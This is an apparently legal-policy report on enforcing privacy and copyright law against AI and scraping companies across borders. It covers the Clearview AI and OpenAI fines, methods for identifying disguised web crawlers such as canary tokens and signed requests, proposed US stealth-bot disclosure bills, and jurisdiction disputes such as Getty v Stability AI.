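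Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled the case for October 2026 (Crane, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, 2026) and heard it from 19 to 21 October (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour or that its processing relates to its customers' monitoring. It also argues that work for foreign states is exempt. Privacy International, which intervened on the regulator's side, told the court that the appeal must fail if Clearview itself monitors people in the UK.

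No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. If Clearview loses, the case will normally return to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was justified. No court has yet considered those questions, more than four years after the regulator issued the fine. The deletion order may worry Clearview more than the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that such an order could end its business.

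### Pursuing the managers

When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it would investigate whether Clearview's managers were personally liable. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said directors can be liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR, have the power to stop it and choose not to. A manager who travels to Europe or owns property there is easier to reach than a company with no European presence. But no fine against a manager had been reported by early December 2026.

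On 28 October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. Section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act allows up to a year in prison for certain unlawful uses of personal data for profit. A conviction could make it risky for an executive to travel to Europe, even if the United States refused extradition.

The wording of the offence is a problem for the complaint, because it covers only data that a person has a legitimate interest in keeping secret. Clearview can argue that its photographs were on public websites. Prosecutors could reply that the face measurements were not public, because Clearview created them. The prosecutors' argument seems stronger, but a criminal court may be reluctant to extend an offence to cover a new technology.

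European regulators can also act against Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using the service. Such fines can discourage European police from buying searches, but they have little effect on Clearview, which makes its money outside Europe.

### Clearview in Illinois

Clearview could not ignore Illinois law so easily, because it is a Delaware corporation headquartered in New York, and American courts have power over the company and its property. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 generally requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it broke the law recklessly or on purpose.

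The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under this law and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving private companies access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview also blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in Illinois and stopped analysing faces in images from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". The court could punish Clearview for disobeying the resulting injunction, which changed its business more visibly than the European fines did.

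People in the database have had less success getting money. A separate class action, covering everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, led to a settlement in which Clearview would pay no cash at first. If Clearview went public or was sold, the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company, about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval.

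The parties chose this unusual arrangement because Clearview had so little money. The mediator, a retired judge, said the company could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. In theory, damages of $1,000 for each of Illinois's more than 12 million residents would exceed $12 billion. The Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026) noted that even if the class had won at trial, it might have received a few cents on the dollar, or nothing, in a bankruptcy.

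Critics objected that the settlement would pay people with a stake in the company that had invaded their privacy, so they would gain as Clearview found more customers for its face searches. Biometric Update reports in *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* that 23 state attorneys general opposed the deal. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval because nobody had separately represented the members from most other states, who would get one share each while members from Illinois got ten. The judges did not consider paying the class through a stake inherently wrong, so a similar deal could return.

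The class's bargaining position had already weakened. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the same court held that a 2024 amendment applied to pending cases, which limited damages in those cases to one award per person rather than one per scan.

Clearview is still developing its product. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

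### OpenAI's Italian fine

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so every national regulator could act against it. Italy's regulator, the Garante, moved fastest. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy.

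Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante then restored access and continued its investigation.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The fine was only partly about training data. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis, but also that it had failed to report the March fault, inform people properly or verify users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the decision as Europe's only final GDPR enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

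OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. OpenAI provided it in May 2025, so Italy would probably have got its money if the fine had been upheld. No European regulator has obtained anything similar from Clearview.

### Why the Rome court annulled it

The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 and published its reasons on 28 May. It held that Italy no longer had the power to impose the fine because of the GDPR's one-stop shop. Under this rule, if a company has its main establishment in an EU country, that country's regulator is the single lead on its cross-border cases. The court did not decide whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

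The order of events decided the case:

1. On 24 March 2023 OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary.
2. On 26 January 2024 the Garante formally started proceedings that could lead to a fine.
3. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment, and so became its lead regulator.
4. On 2 November 2024 the Garante imposed the fine.

The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024, and had sent Ireland only the material on continuing ones. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that move or open an establishment during an investigation. She read it as transferring every case without a final decision to the new lead regulator. Otherwise, she reasoned, a court would have to examine the violations in detail just to decide which regulator could investigate them.

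ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's article, adds that the court considered the exceptions to the one-stop shop and found that none applied. These exceptions let a national regulator handle a purely local case, take urgent temporary measures or act if the lead regulator declines to. Other regulators investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland, which the judge took as support for her reading.

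The court's rule is clear and prevents two regulators from deciding different parts of the same case, but it also gives a foreign company under investigation a good reason to open an EU office before the final decision. ADVANT Nctm calls the choice of country and the speed of getting recognition "a strategic lever for risk management". The court did not find that OpenAI had set up its subsidiary to escape the Italian regulator, and a company with millions of European users has ordinary reasons to open an office in Dublin.

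In March, the Cross-Border Data Forum saw an appeal by the Garante as a real possibility. ADVANT Nctm's article of 17 June reported no appeal and described the Italian part of the case as closed "for now". The Irish regulator can still rule on the underlying accusations.

Clearview and OpenAI have both avoided paying fines. Clearview stayed out of the EU, so several regulators were free to fine it but none could collect. OpenAI set up an establishment in the EU, which made a fine collectable but took the case away from the regulator that wanted to impose it. Clearview could not now erase its old fines by doing the same, because under the Rome court's reasoning a new establishment does not affect final decisions.

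### Is the one-stop shop to blame?

Critics say the one-stop shop gives too much power to Ireland, where Google, Meta, Apple and many other technology companies have their European headquarters. PPC Land recounts a complaint about Meta filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Irish regulator had to investigate the complaint. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish fine* (2026), the Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but has collected barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent.

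That figure mostly reflects delayed rather than lost money, because Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and companies often appeal. The companies also have offices and assets in Ireland from which a court can collect. Still, a fine is a weaker deterrent when a company pays it many years later, and courts will overturn some fines. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled the €746 million fine that Amazon's lead regulator had imposed over targeted advertising. The court largely upheld the findings of violations but ruled that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

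The lead-regulator system has a reasonable defence, because without it an AI company could face 30 investigations of the same training run and receive conflicting orders. Other regulators can also object to a lead regulator's draft decision and take the dispute to the EDPB, whose ruling is binding. After they did this over WhatsApp's privacy notices, Ireland had to raise its proposed fine, eventually to €225 million. Lead regulators in other countries have also imposed very large fines. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority took that case because Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam.

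The Irish privacy regulator has also changed how AI companies use personal data without issuing fines. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. It resumed nearly a year later, with clearer notices and a better way to object. In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed the following month to stop that use permanently. These results came much faster than the fines. But both companies were using posts from their own platforms and had Irish subsidiaries that the regulator could take to court, unlike a foreign scraper with no office or users in Europe.

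## Finding out who runs a crawler, and bills that would require disclosure

The regulators that fined Clearview and OpenAI knew whom to fine because both companies sell products under their own names. A website owner who finds 200,000 unexplained requests in a server log has to work out who sent them before suing anyone or complaining to a regulator.

### What a server log shows

A typical website log entry records the time, the page requested, the user-agent string and the network address that received the reply. If the string names GPTBot, the site's owner can compare the address with the list of GPTBot addresses that OpenAI publishes. The owner can't check a string that names Chrome this way, because Chrome runs on billions of devices and has no such list.

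The network address is harder to falsify, because the server's reply has to reach it. Public registries show which organisation holds each block of addresses, but that organisation is often a cloud company, such as Amazon or Google, that rents servers to many customers. Only the cloud company's records show who was renting a particular address at a given time. A site usually needs a court order to see those records, and the company may have deleted them by the time the order arrives.

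If the operator uses a residential proxy service, the IP address in the log belongs to somebody's home, because the service relays its customers' requests through household computers and phones. Some of the owners agreed to this in exchange for a free app or a small payment, perhaps without reading the terms. Others have infected devices. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of YunHe Wang, whom it accused of running 911 S5, a proxy service built on infected home computers with more than 19 million IP addresses. A publisher that traced a scraper to one of those addresses would have found a household that knew nothing about it. To identify the operator, the publisher would have needed the proxy service's customer records, and such services are often based abroad.

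Sites also look at how visitors behave, such as the order in which they request pages and how their software opens a connection. These clues can suggest that visits from 10,000 homes came from one program. They are good enough for blocking, because a mistake only makes an innocent reader solve a CAPTCHA. They are much weaker as evidence in court, because they identify a kind of software rather than its owner.

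A company accused of running a crawler can dispute the claim even when the accuser handles a large share of the web's traffic. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers that posed as Chrome to read sites that had refused its named bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, an outside automated-browser service it used only occasionally. Cloudflare had tested this on new websites of its own, so its accusation was stronger than a guess from logs. But a court would still have had to decide which of the disputed requests Perplexity was responsible for.

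### Pages that arrive through somebody else

A developer can train on Common Crawl's archive without appearing in the logs of the sites it contains. A filtered version of the archive made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A publisher's log from those years would show visits from Common Crawl's bot, CCBot, but nothing linking them to OpenAI. The publisher can now disallow CCBot, but that does not remove the copies developers have already downloaded.

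Developers also buy data from scraping companies, or retrieve it from search results, as Reddit alleges Perplexity did through SerpApi. The site's log then shows the supplier or the search engine. Only contracts and invoices show who bought the data, and outsiders rarely see them before a lawsuit.

This separation can have innocent reasons. A university, a start-up and a large AI company may all have good reasons to use one shared archive instead of each crawling the web again, and websites benefit from the lower traffic. But a site then can't tell from its own records who ended up with its text.

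### Marking the text

A site that cannot identify a visitor may still recognise its own words when a chatbot repeats them. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested a systematic way of doing this. A canary token is a piece of marked information that somebody plants so that its reappearance will reveal who took it. The researchers gave each visitor to their websites a different set of tokens:

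1. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food.
2. When a new visitor arrived, their software filled the blanks with random values and recorded who had received them. It counted each combination of user-agent string and network as one visitor, and showed a returning visitor the same values.
3. After two months they asked 22 chatbots about the people and companies, with a follow-up question about other versions of each site.
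4. They linked a chatbot to a visitor if its answers contained at least two of that visitor's values.

Suppose a website shows one visitor a page saying that Alice comes from New York and likes ice cream, and shows every other visitor something else. If a chatbot repeats both details, it probably got them from the page that the first visitor collected.

The team put the odds of one coincidental match with a particular visitor at roughly one in a thousand, and of two at one in a million. The average site had about 592 visitors, so the chance that a given pair of invented details would match any visitor's pair is several hundred times higher than one in a million, though still below one in a thousand. Two matches are a good lead, but a court would reasonably want more evidence.

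The method worked for 18 of the 22 chatbots. The other four, including DeepSeek, returned nothing about the sites. The chatbots' makers had publicly declared ten of the crawlers it identified, which helps validate the method. For example, ChatGPT's answers contained details that the sites had given to OAI-SearchBot.

The chatbots Grok (xAI), ERNIE (Baidu), Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot), Solar (Upstage) and Reka all repeated details given to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers. Kimi's answers matched visitors using the names of eight different browsers and other applications. Seiden and colleagues infer that Kimi rotates through a list of names, possibly to avoid bot detection.

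The paper reports that ten of the 18 chatbots returned text collected by the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and many of the chatbots' makers had no connection with the search engine. Claude's use of Brave was already public, but Perplexity's and Qwen's apparent use of Google's results was not. The researchers checked that the visits identified as Googlebot came from Google's network, which ruled out impersonation by another crawler. To keep its text out of the chatbots that appear to use Google's results, a site might have to leave Google's search results altogether.

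In a second experiment, the researchers took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file that banned all bots from the other ten. Twelve chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped in both cases. The 12 companies or their suppliers could have stored the pages earlier, so this result is not evidence that the companies broke the ban. Because a returning visitor always received the same values, the researchers could not tell from the tokens whether a page had been copied before or after the ban. A publisher collecting evidence for a lawsuit should change the values regularly, so that each one also indicates a date.

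Seiden and colleagues list other limits. They used only 20 websites and sent their questions from one American university's network, so they may have missed crawlers that companies use elsewhere. Their short observation period mostly captured pages retrieved to answer questions, not pages collected for training. Newspapers would also have trouble using the method because they can't give every reader a different version of the facts. They could vary the wording instead, but a chatbot that paraphrases an article would probably erase those differences.

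A token's biggest legal limit is that it connects a chatbot to a visit without showing who arranged the visit. If Grok repeats text given to a supposed Chrome user, xAI may have sent the request itself or bought the page from somebody who did. Still, the publisher now knows which company to question, which it could not have learned from the log alone. Reddit says it ran a similar test before suing, planting a post that only Google's crawler could see and then finding its contents in Perplexity's answers.

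### Signed requests

Anyone can impersonate an honest operator by using its crawler's name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed technical standard that Cloudflare has promoted, lets a bot prove its identity with a cryptographic signature.

The operator creates two linked keys, a private one that produces signatures and a public one that checks them. It publishes the public key at a standard address on its web domain. Its bot signs part of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the signature's expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor can copy the bot's name but cannot sign without the private key. A signature copied from a visit to one site will not work at another, and it soon expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025.

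Signed requests are much better than user-agent strings for a site that wants to admit one company's bot and block its imitators. They also work when a bot changes network address, so they are more convenient than a published list of addresses. But a valid signature proves only that whoever controls the key sent the request. It doesn't show what the operator will do with the page, and an operator can register a new domain under a meaningless name. Email providers have used comparable signatures for about two decades, and spammers sign messages from their own domains.

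A missing signature proves even less, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. A site could refuse every unsigned bot, but it would first have to tell those bots from human visitors, which stealth crawlers are designed to make difficult. Web Bot Auth therefore identifies only the operators who choose to take part, who are the ones a site could already identify most easily.

Strict use of the standard would also have drawbacks. If the large networks blocked unsigned bots by default, a student or small archive might need to register a crawler before it could read much of the public web. Cloudflare in particular would have considerable influence over which crawlers got access.

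### The New York and federal bills

Legislators have tried to require disclosure. New York's bill would protect news organisations, while the federal bill would cover every website. The table compares the two bills.

| | New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act (S9934A) | Federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | News sources with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Any website, digital platform or online service |
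| Duty | Disclose the software, its version, the company behind it and every use the content could be put to | Disclose the bot's identity and purpose, including proposed uses of the content |
| Conduct banned | Deploying an undisclosed crawler in a way that would burden a news source or cause it economic harm | Using an undisclosed bot in a way likely to burden a site's technical or commercial operation; disguising a bot as a person for use with generative AI |
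| Maximum penalty | $15,000 a day for each violation | $53,000 for each violation |
| Enforcer | New York's attorney general | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general |
| Status | Passed by both houses by 8 June 2026; awaiting the governor in mid-October | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026; Senate version introduced on 18 November |

The first version of New York's bill covered only print and digital publications. The amended text, *Senate Bill S9934A* (New York State Senate, 2026), added the disclosure duty and extended the protection to broadcasters. *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act Passes* (TALKERS magazine, 2026) reported that both houses voted for the bill. New York's legislature often sends a bill to the governor months after passing it, so a wait until autumn did not by itself suggest that Governor Kathy Hochul would veto it. Even if she signed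 it, the law might not survive federal efforts to override state AI laws.

The federal figure of $53,000 comes from a July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026). The ban in the introduced bill, as quoted in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026), matches the draft's wording. The penalty appears to be unchanged too, because *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026) still gave it as $53,000 two months after the bill's introduction. In 2025, the FTC could already seek a similar amount, $53,088, for each violation of some of its existing rules. Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced the Senate version, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

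Neither bill defines what counts as one violation. If a crawler made a million disguised page requests and each counted as a violation, the federal maximum would be $53 billion, which no court is likely to impose. If the whole campaign counted as one violation, the maximum would be $53,000, a trivial sum for a large AI developer. New York's daily penalty has a similar problem. One violation lasting a year could cost about $5.5 million, but the total would be far higher if every news site visited counted separately.

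The federal draft also requires a bot to disclose its purpose in a format that the website's operator "can access", but it does not specify a format or give the FTC authority to write regulations that would. Two honest crawler operators might choose incompatible formats and both be unsure whether they had complied. A standard such as Web Bot Auth could partly solve this problem if a court or the industry treated it as sufficient.

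British news publishers are backing a proposal with a similar aim, the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill. A civil rule on deceptive crawlers would be useful in Britain because the Computer Misuse Act gives website owners no right to damages. Like the American bills, such a rule would be hard to enforce if a publisher could not tell whose crawler had visited.

### Disclosure is not permission

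The federal bill would require a bot to identify itself, but not to obey a site's instructions. An AI developer could announce that its crawler was collecting pages for training, ignore a ban in robots.txt and still comply with the bill. The site would then have to block the crawler, which is easier when the crawler uses its real name. The bill would give publishers no new right to refuse copying or to be paid for it, although Wicker's news release presented the bill as a protection for intellectual property.

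New York's text works in much the same way. It defines a crawler as software that retrieves or accesses a website, and its examples include a "client" and a "user agent". Read literally, that covers an ordinary web browser, which doesn't disclose what the reader will do with an article. The reader would normally escape liability because the act bans only deployments that would burden the news source or cause it economic harm. But an ad blocker also costs a newspaper money, so the legislature should have excluded ordinary browsing explicitly.

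The required list of purposes could also penalize honest operators. Operators would have to disclose "all uses and purposes" that the content could serve. An archive such as Common Crawl, which lets anyone download its pages, cannot know them all. It would have to risk the penalty or write a description so broad that publishers would learn very little from it.

The federal bill is better drafted in one respect, which is that it applies to anyone who deploys a stealth bot, directs one or causes somebody else to deploy one. As Brown points out, a business that buys web data may therefore need to ask how its supplier collected it. New York's ban applies to an operator that deploys the crawler. It defines "operator" to include affiliates and beneficial owners, so a company could not easily avoid the ban by using a subsidiary, but the ban may not cover a customer of an independent supplier. An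 AI developer that bought scraped articles would probably have a better defence in New York than under the federal bill.

### Can a New York publisher sue?

The New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), the companion to the amended Senate bill, gives only the attorney general express power to sue under it. Tobitt reported that publishers would be able to seek damages and an injunction, which the bill's text does not support. New York courts sometimes infer a private right to sue, but they are reluctant to do so when the legislature has assigned enforcement to a public official.

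The attorney general would have an easier case than a publisher suing under the CFAA, because the state would not have to prove actual injury. It would still have to show that the crawler was deployed in a way that *would* burden a news source or cause it economic harm. The bill would be most useful if the attorney general were willing to spend staff time on crawlers, which a publisher cannot compel.

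Before suing anyone, a publisher would be able to ask a court clerk to issue a subpoena, an order to hand over information, to a service provider. The provider would have to preserve relevant evidence and promptly disclose any information it held that could identify the alleged violator. The publisher could then give the name to the attorney general or use it in its own lawsuit over, for example, breach of contract or server damage.

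The subpoena provision could be the most valuable part of the bill, because many publishers get stuck trying to identify who runs a crawler. The bill's definition of a service provider covers companies that transmit or route communications between points their users choose. Internet access companies and residential proxy services fit that definition well. Companies that rent out servers fit it less obviously, although many crawlers run on rented servers. A subpoena would also produce nothing if the provider had kept no records, and a proxy service in another country might ignore it.

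The subpoena power also creates a privacy risk. New York's existing rule on disclosure before a lawsuit requires a court order, and judges ordinarily expect the applicant to show a viable claim. The bill cites that rule but requires the clerk to issue the subpoena within a reasonable time, and it sets no test for the publisher's evidence. A newspaper that traced suspicious requests to a home connection could learn the name of a subscriber whose only involvement was owning an infected television. Requiring a judge to review each request would be worth the delay.

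### Publishers against the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Disclosure would help publishers, who can't block, charge or negotiate with a crawler disguised as a reader. The office of Rep. Laurel Lee, the House bill's sponsor, says disguised bots also impose infrastructure costs and make it harder to separate legitimate automation from malicious activity. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* quotes Lee as saying that operators are "too often left in the dark" about who is accessing their systems.

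The proposal has wide support in the industry. The News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026) announced a letter from 131 organisations on the day the Senate version appeared. Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill* describes the signatories as publishers, other content businesses and technology organisations from dozens of states and countries. The signatories have a financial interest in the bill, since a developer that has to identify itself is easier to charge for a licence, but their complaint about disguised traffic could still be valid.

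EFF opposes both American bills. In August it joined a group of 18 civil society organisations in asking Hochul to reject New York's bill. Alajaji and Noble (2026), in *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject*, quote the letter's warning that a measure "framed as" protecting local journalism harms free expression. Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*, accept that aggressive crawlers increasingly slow websites down or take them offline, but object to unmasking all bots in response.

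The paper's title makes a fair point about the federal bill. A crawler that overwhelmed a small website would comply with the bill if it had truthfully identified itself first, but a low-traffic crawler that a researcher had disguised for a good reason could violate it.

Brown gives the example of a study in which a researcher sends requests from different places to find out whether a shop shows different customers different prices. If every request named the university and the purpose of the study, the shop could show the researcher its standard price and keep varying the price for its customers. Journalists investigating a company, security researchers and lawyers collecting evidence of counterfeiting have similar reasons not to identify themselves.

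Many of these people would fall outside the federal bill's first ban, because it applies only to bots likely to damage or burden the site. But the burden can be "commercial" as well as technical, and a shop might argue that an investigation of its prices would reduce its sales. The second ban has no such requirement and covers anyone who intentionally disguises a bot as a human user "in connection with" a generative AI model. A reporter who collected pages with a disguised bot and sorted them with ChatGPT might fall within it. Investigators increasingly use these models for that kind of work.

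The objection is weaker against New York's bill, which would not protect the shop, so a reporter could still test its prices anonymously. But the bill could affect people who study the press, such as a researcher who checks whether newspapers change published articles without saying so. It could therefore make newspapers harder to investigate than supermarkets, which would be a strange result for a law meant to protect journalism.

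Disclosure requirements could also be challenged under the First Amendment. American courts have long protected anonymous speech, and in *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018) a federal judge in Washington let a First Amendment claim proceed from researchers who wanted to use false accounts to test websites for discrimination. He reasoned that scraping public information was a way of recording what the researchers were already entitled to see. This early ruling in one case does not establish that a commercial crawler has a right to present itself as a Chrome browser. A court might well accept a disclosure duty for large AI companies but refuse to apply it to a journalist.

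A narrower law could give publishers most of what they want by forbidding operators of large commercial crawlers to lie about who they are, while exempting research, journalism, archiving and security testing. Legislators would have to define those exemptions carefully, because an AI company would be tempted to call its data collection research. LAION won with that argument in Hamburg, even though companies later used its dataset commercially.

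### Who would start telling the truth?

A disclosure duty is weak against hidden operators because a state can punish them only after discovering who they are. The attorney general would start with the same logs as the publisher. If those logs contained only browser names and home IP addresses, a $15,000 daily penalty would be no easier to collect than a smaller one.

A disclosure requirement could favour dishonest operators. Many sites already block AI crawlers by name, so a crawler that identifies itself may lose access to pages that a disguised competitor can still read. A company deciding whether to comply would have to weigh that loss against the chance of getting caught.

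The bills would still matter for companies whose identity is known. Chen and colleagues traced disguised requests to xAI, and Amazon knew that Perplexity made Comet when it complained that the browser was disguised as Chrome. The difficulty in such cases was finding a law that forbade the disguise. The federal bill would avoid the questions of access and copyright owners' authority that hindered Amazon's claim against Perplexity and Google's against SerpApi. The FTC would mainly have to show that the company had disguised a bot as a person, on purpose and for use with generative AI.

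Evidence can also emerge later. An employee may disclose how a crawler worked, or a copyright suit may force a developer to hand over its contracts with data suppliers. The federal draft gives the government six years to sue, so a company could still be sued years after a publisher failed to identify its crawler. Canary tokens would also give investigators a reason to demand a particular company's records.

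Companies outside the United States would have less to fear. Of the six chatbots that Seiden and colleagues linked to browser-like visitors, only Grok and Reka belong to American companies. ERNIE, Qwen and Kimi are Chinese, and Solar is South Korean. Even if an American regulator could prove who had sent those visitors, it would still have to bring the foreign company before a court and find assets to seize.

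## Suing and collecting across borders

A claim against a foreign AI company that copied a website may fail before collection becomes an issue, because the law of the website's country may not cover what the company did abroad. Lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules for conduct, including conduct abroad. Adjudicative jurisdiction is its courts' power to hear a case against a particular party. Enforcement jurisdiction is its power to make that party obey or pay, for example by seizing a bank account.

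States often make rules for foreigners, and their courts hear many cases against foreign companies. But international law has been clear since the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not use force or seize property in another state's territory without permission. EU regulators could therefore fine Clearview under the GDPR, but they could not send bailiffs to its New York office.

### One crawler in four countries

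Suppose that a company in Singapore runs a crawler on rented servers in Brazil. The crawler copies the website of a newspaper in Toronto, and the company uses the articles to train a model in Norway. The newspaper sues for copyright infringement in Ontario. It could fail in three ways:

1. No Canadian rule applies. The company made its copies in Brazil and Norway, and the judge may decide that Canadian copyright law does not cover them. The newspaper then loses even if the company has an office in Toronto and money in a Canadian bank.
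2. The court cannot hear the case. Canadian law may cover the copying because the pages came from Canada, but the company may have too little connection with Ontario for a judge there to have power over it.
3. The newspaper cannot collect. It wins C$1 million, but the company's money is all in Singapore, and a Singapore court may refuse to enforce the judgment.

Suing in Singapore would solve the second and third problems but make the first worse. The company copied nothing there, and Singapore's copyright law in any case lets businesses copy works for computational analysis if they have lawful access to them.

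### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England but could not show that UK copyright law covered the training of the company's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The court clearly had jurisdiction over Stability AI, which is based in London. But UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and by the trial in 2025 Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty dropped the training claim, which also ended its database right claim. Mondaq reports that the judge later had the court's order record that she had not decided the training claim, so the case sets no precedent on whether training in Britain infringes copyright.

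Getty's remaining copyright claim treated the finished model as an import. UK law forbids importing or distributing an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty applied this rule to the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

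On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She accepted that something intangible, such as software, can be an "article", but held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty did win a narrow trade mark ruling over imitation watermarks in some generated images. A week later the Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, so an English claimant with similar proof of memorisation might have a better import claim than Getty's.

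In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, British copyright owners could sue over models trained anywhere, as long as somebody brings the weights into Britain. Such a ruling would probably not help them against a chatbot that runs on foreign servers, because its British users never receive the weights.

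In the United States, Getty had the opposite problem. American law was the natural one to apply to training on American servers, but when Getty sued in Delaware in February 2023, Stability's London company disputed the court's jurisdiction over it. In August 2025, Getty dropped the Delaware case and filed a new one in California.

A court can sometimes apply another country's copyright law. In *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth* (2011), a dispute over Star Wars helmets, the UK Supreme Court held that English judges could hear a claim against an English defendant for infringing American copyright. A claimant in Getty's position might therefore sue in London over training in Virginia. It would have to pay experts to explain American law to the judge, and the defendant could plead fair use.

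### OpenAI's objections in Ontario

Canada's largest news organisations, including The Globe and Mail, CBC/Radio-Canada and the owner of the Toronto Star, sued OpenAI in Ontario in November 2024. They allege copyright infringement, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. OpenAI replied that it was not located in Ontario and did no business there, and that any crawling and training had happened elsewhere, according to Meridian Source's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*. It wanted the publishers to sue in the United States.

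Ontario courts ask whether a dispute has a real and substantial connection with the province. Doing business, committing a wrong or making a relevant contract there can each establish that connection. In November 2025 Justice Kimmel held that her court could hear news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. Cottier and McCann report in *Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute* that she halted the action against four OpenAI companies but let it continue against six, and did not think the United States was clearly the better place for the trial. The Canadian Press reports in *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) that the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026.

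OpenAI can still use the location of its servers as a defence. Sookman (2025) notes that Kimmel did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covers the alleged copying. The Supreme Court of Canada held in a 2004 case on music sent over the internet that the location of the host server was not decisive. That helps the publishers, but the 2004 case was about transmitting music to Canadians, while much of this one is about copying in the United States. The publishers could also win on their contract claim, which does not depend on where copyright law applies.

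Other Canadian claims may not reach trial. Sookman reports that on 24 November 2026 the Federal Court struck out a proposed class action against Meta over AI training.

### ANI v. OpenAI in Delhi

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024, both for training on its articles and for reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. *ANI v. OpenAI* (Kaur, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected that the training had taken place outside India, so an Indian court could not hear that claim, even if it could hear the one about the answers. OpenAI cited Getty's withdrawal of its training claim in London. It also noted that ChatGPT's terms require disputes with users to go to San Francisco courts, and that ANI had used ChatGPT to produce its evidence.

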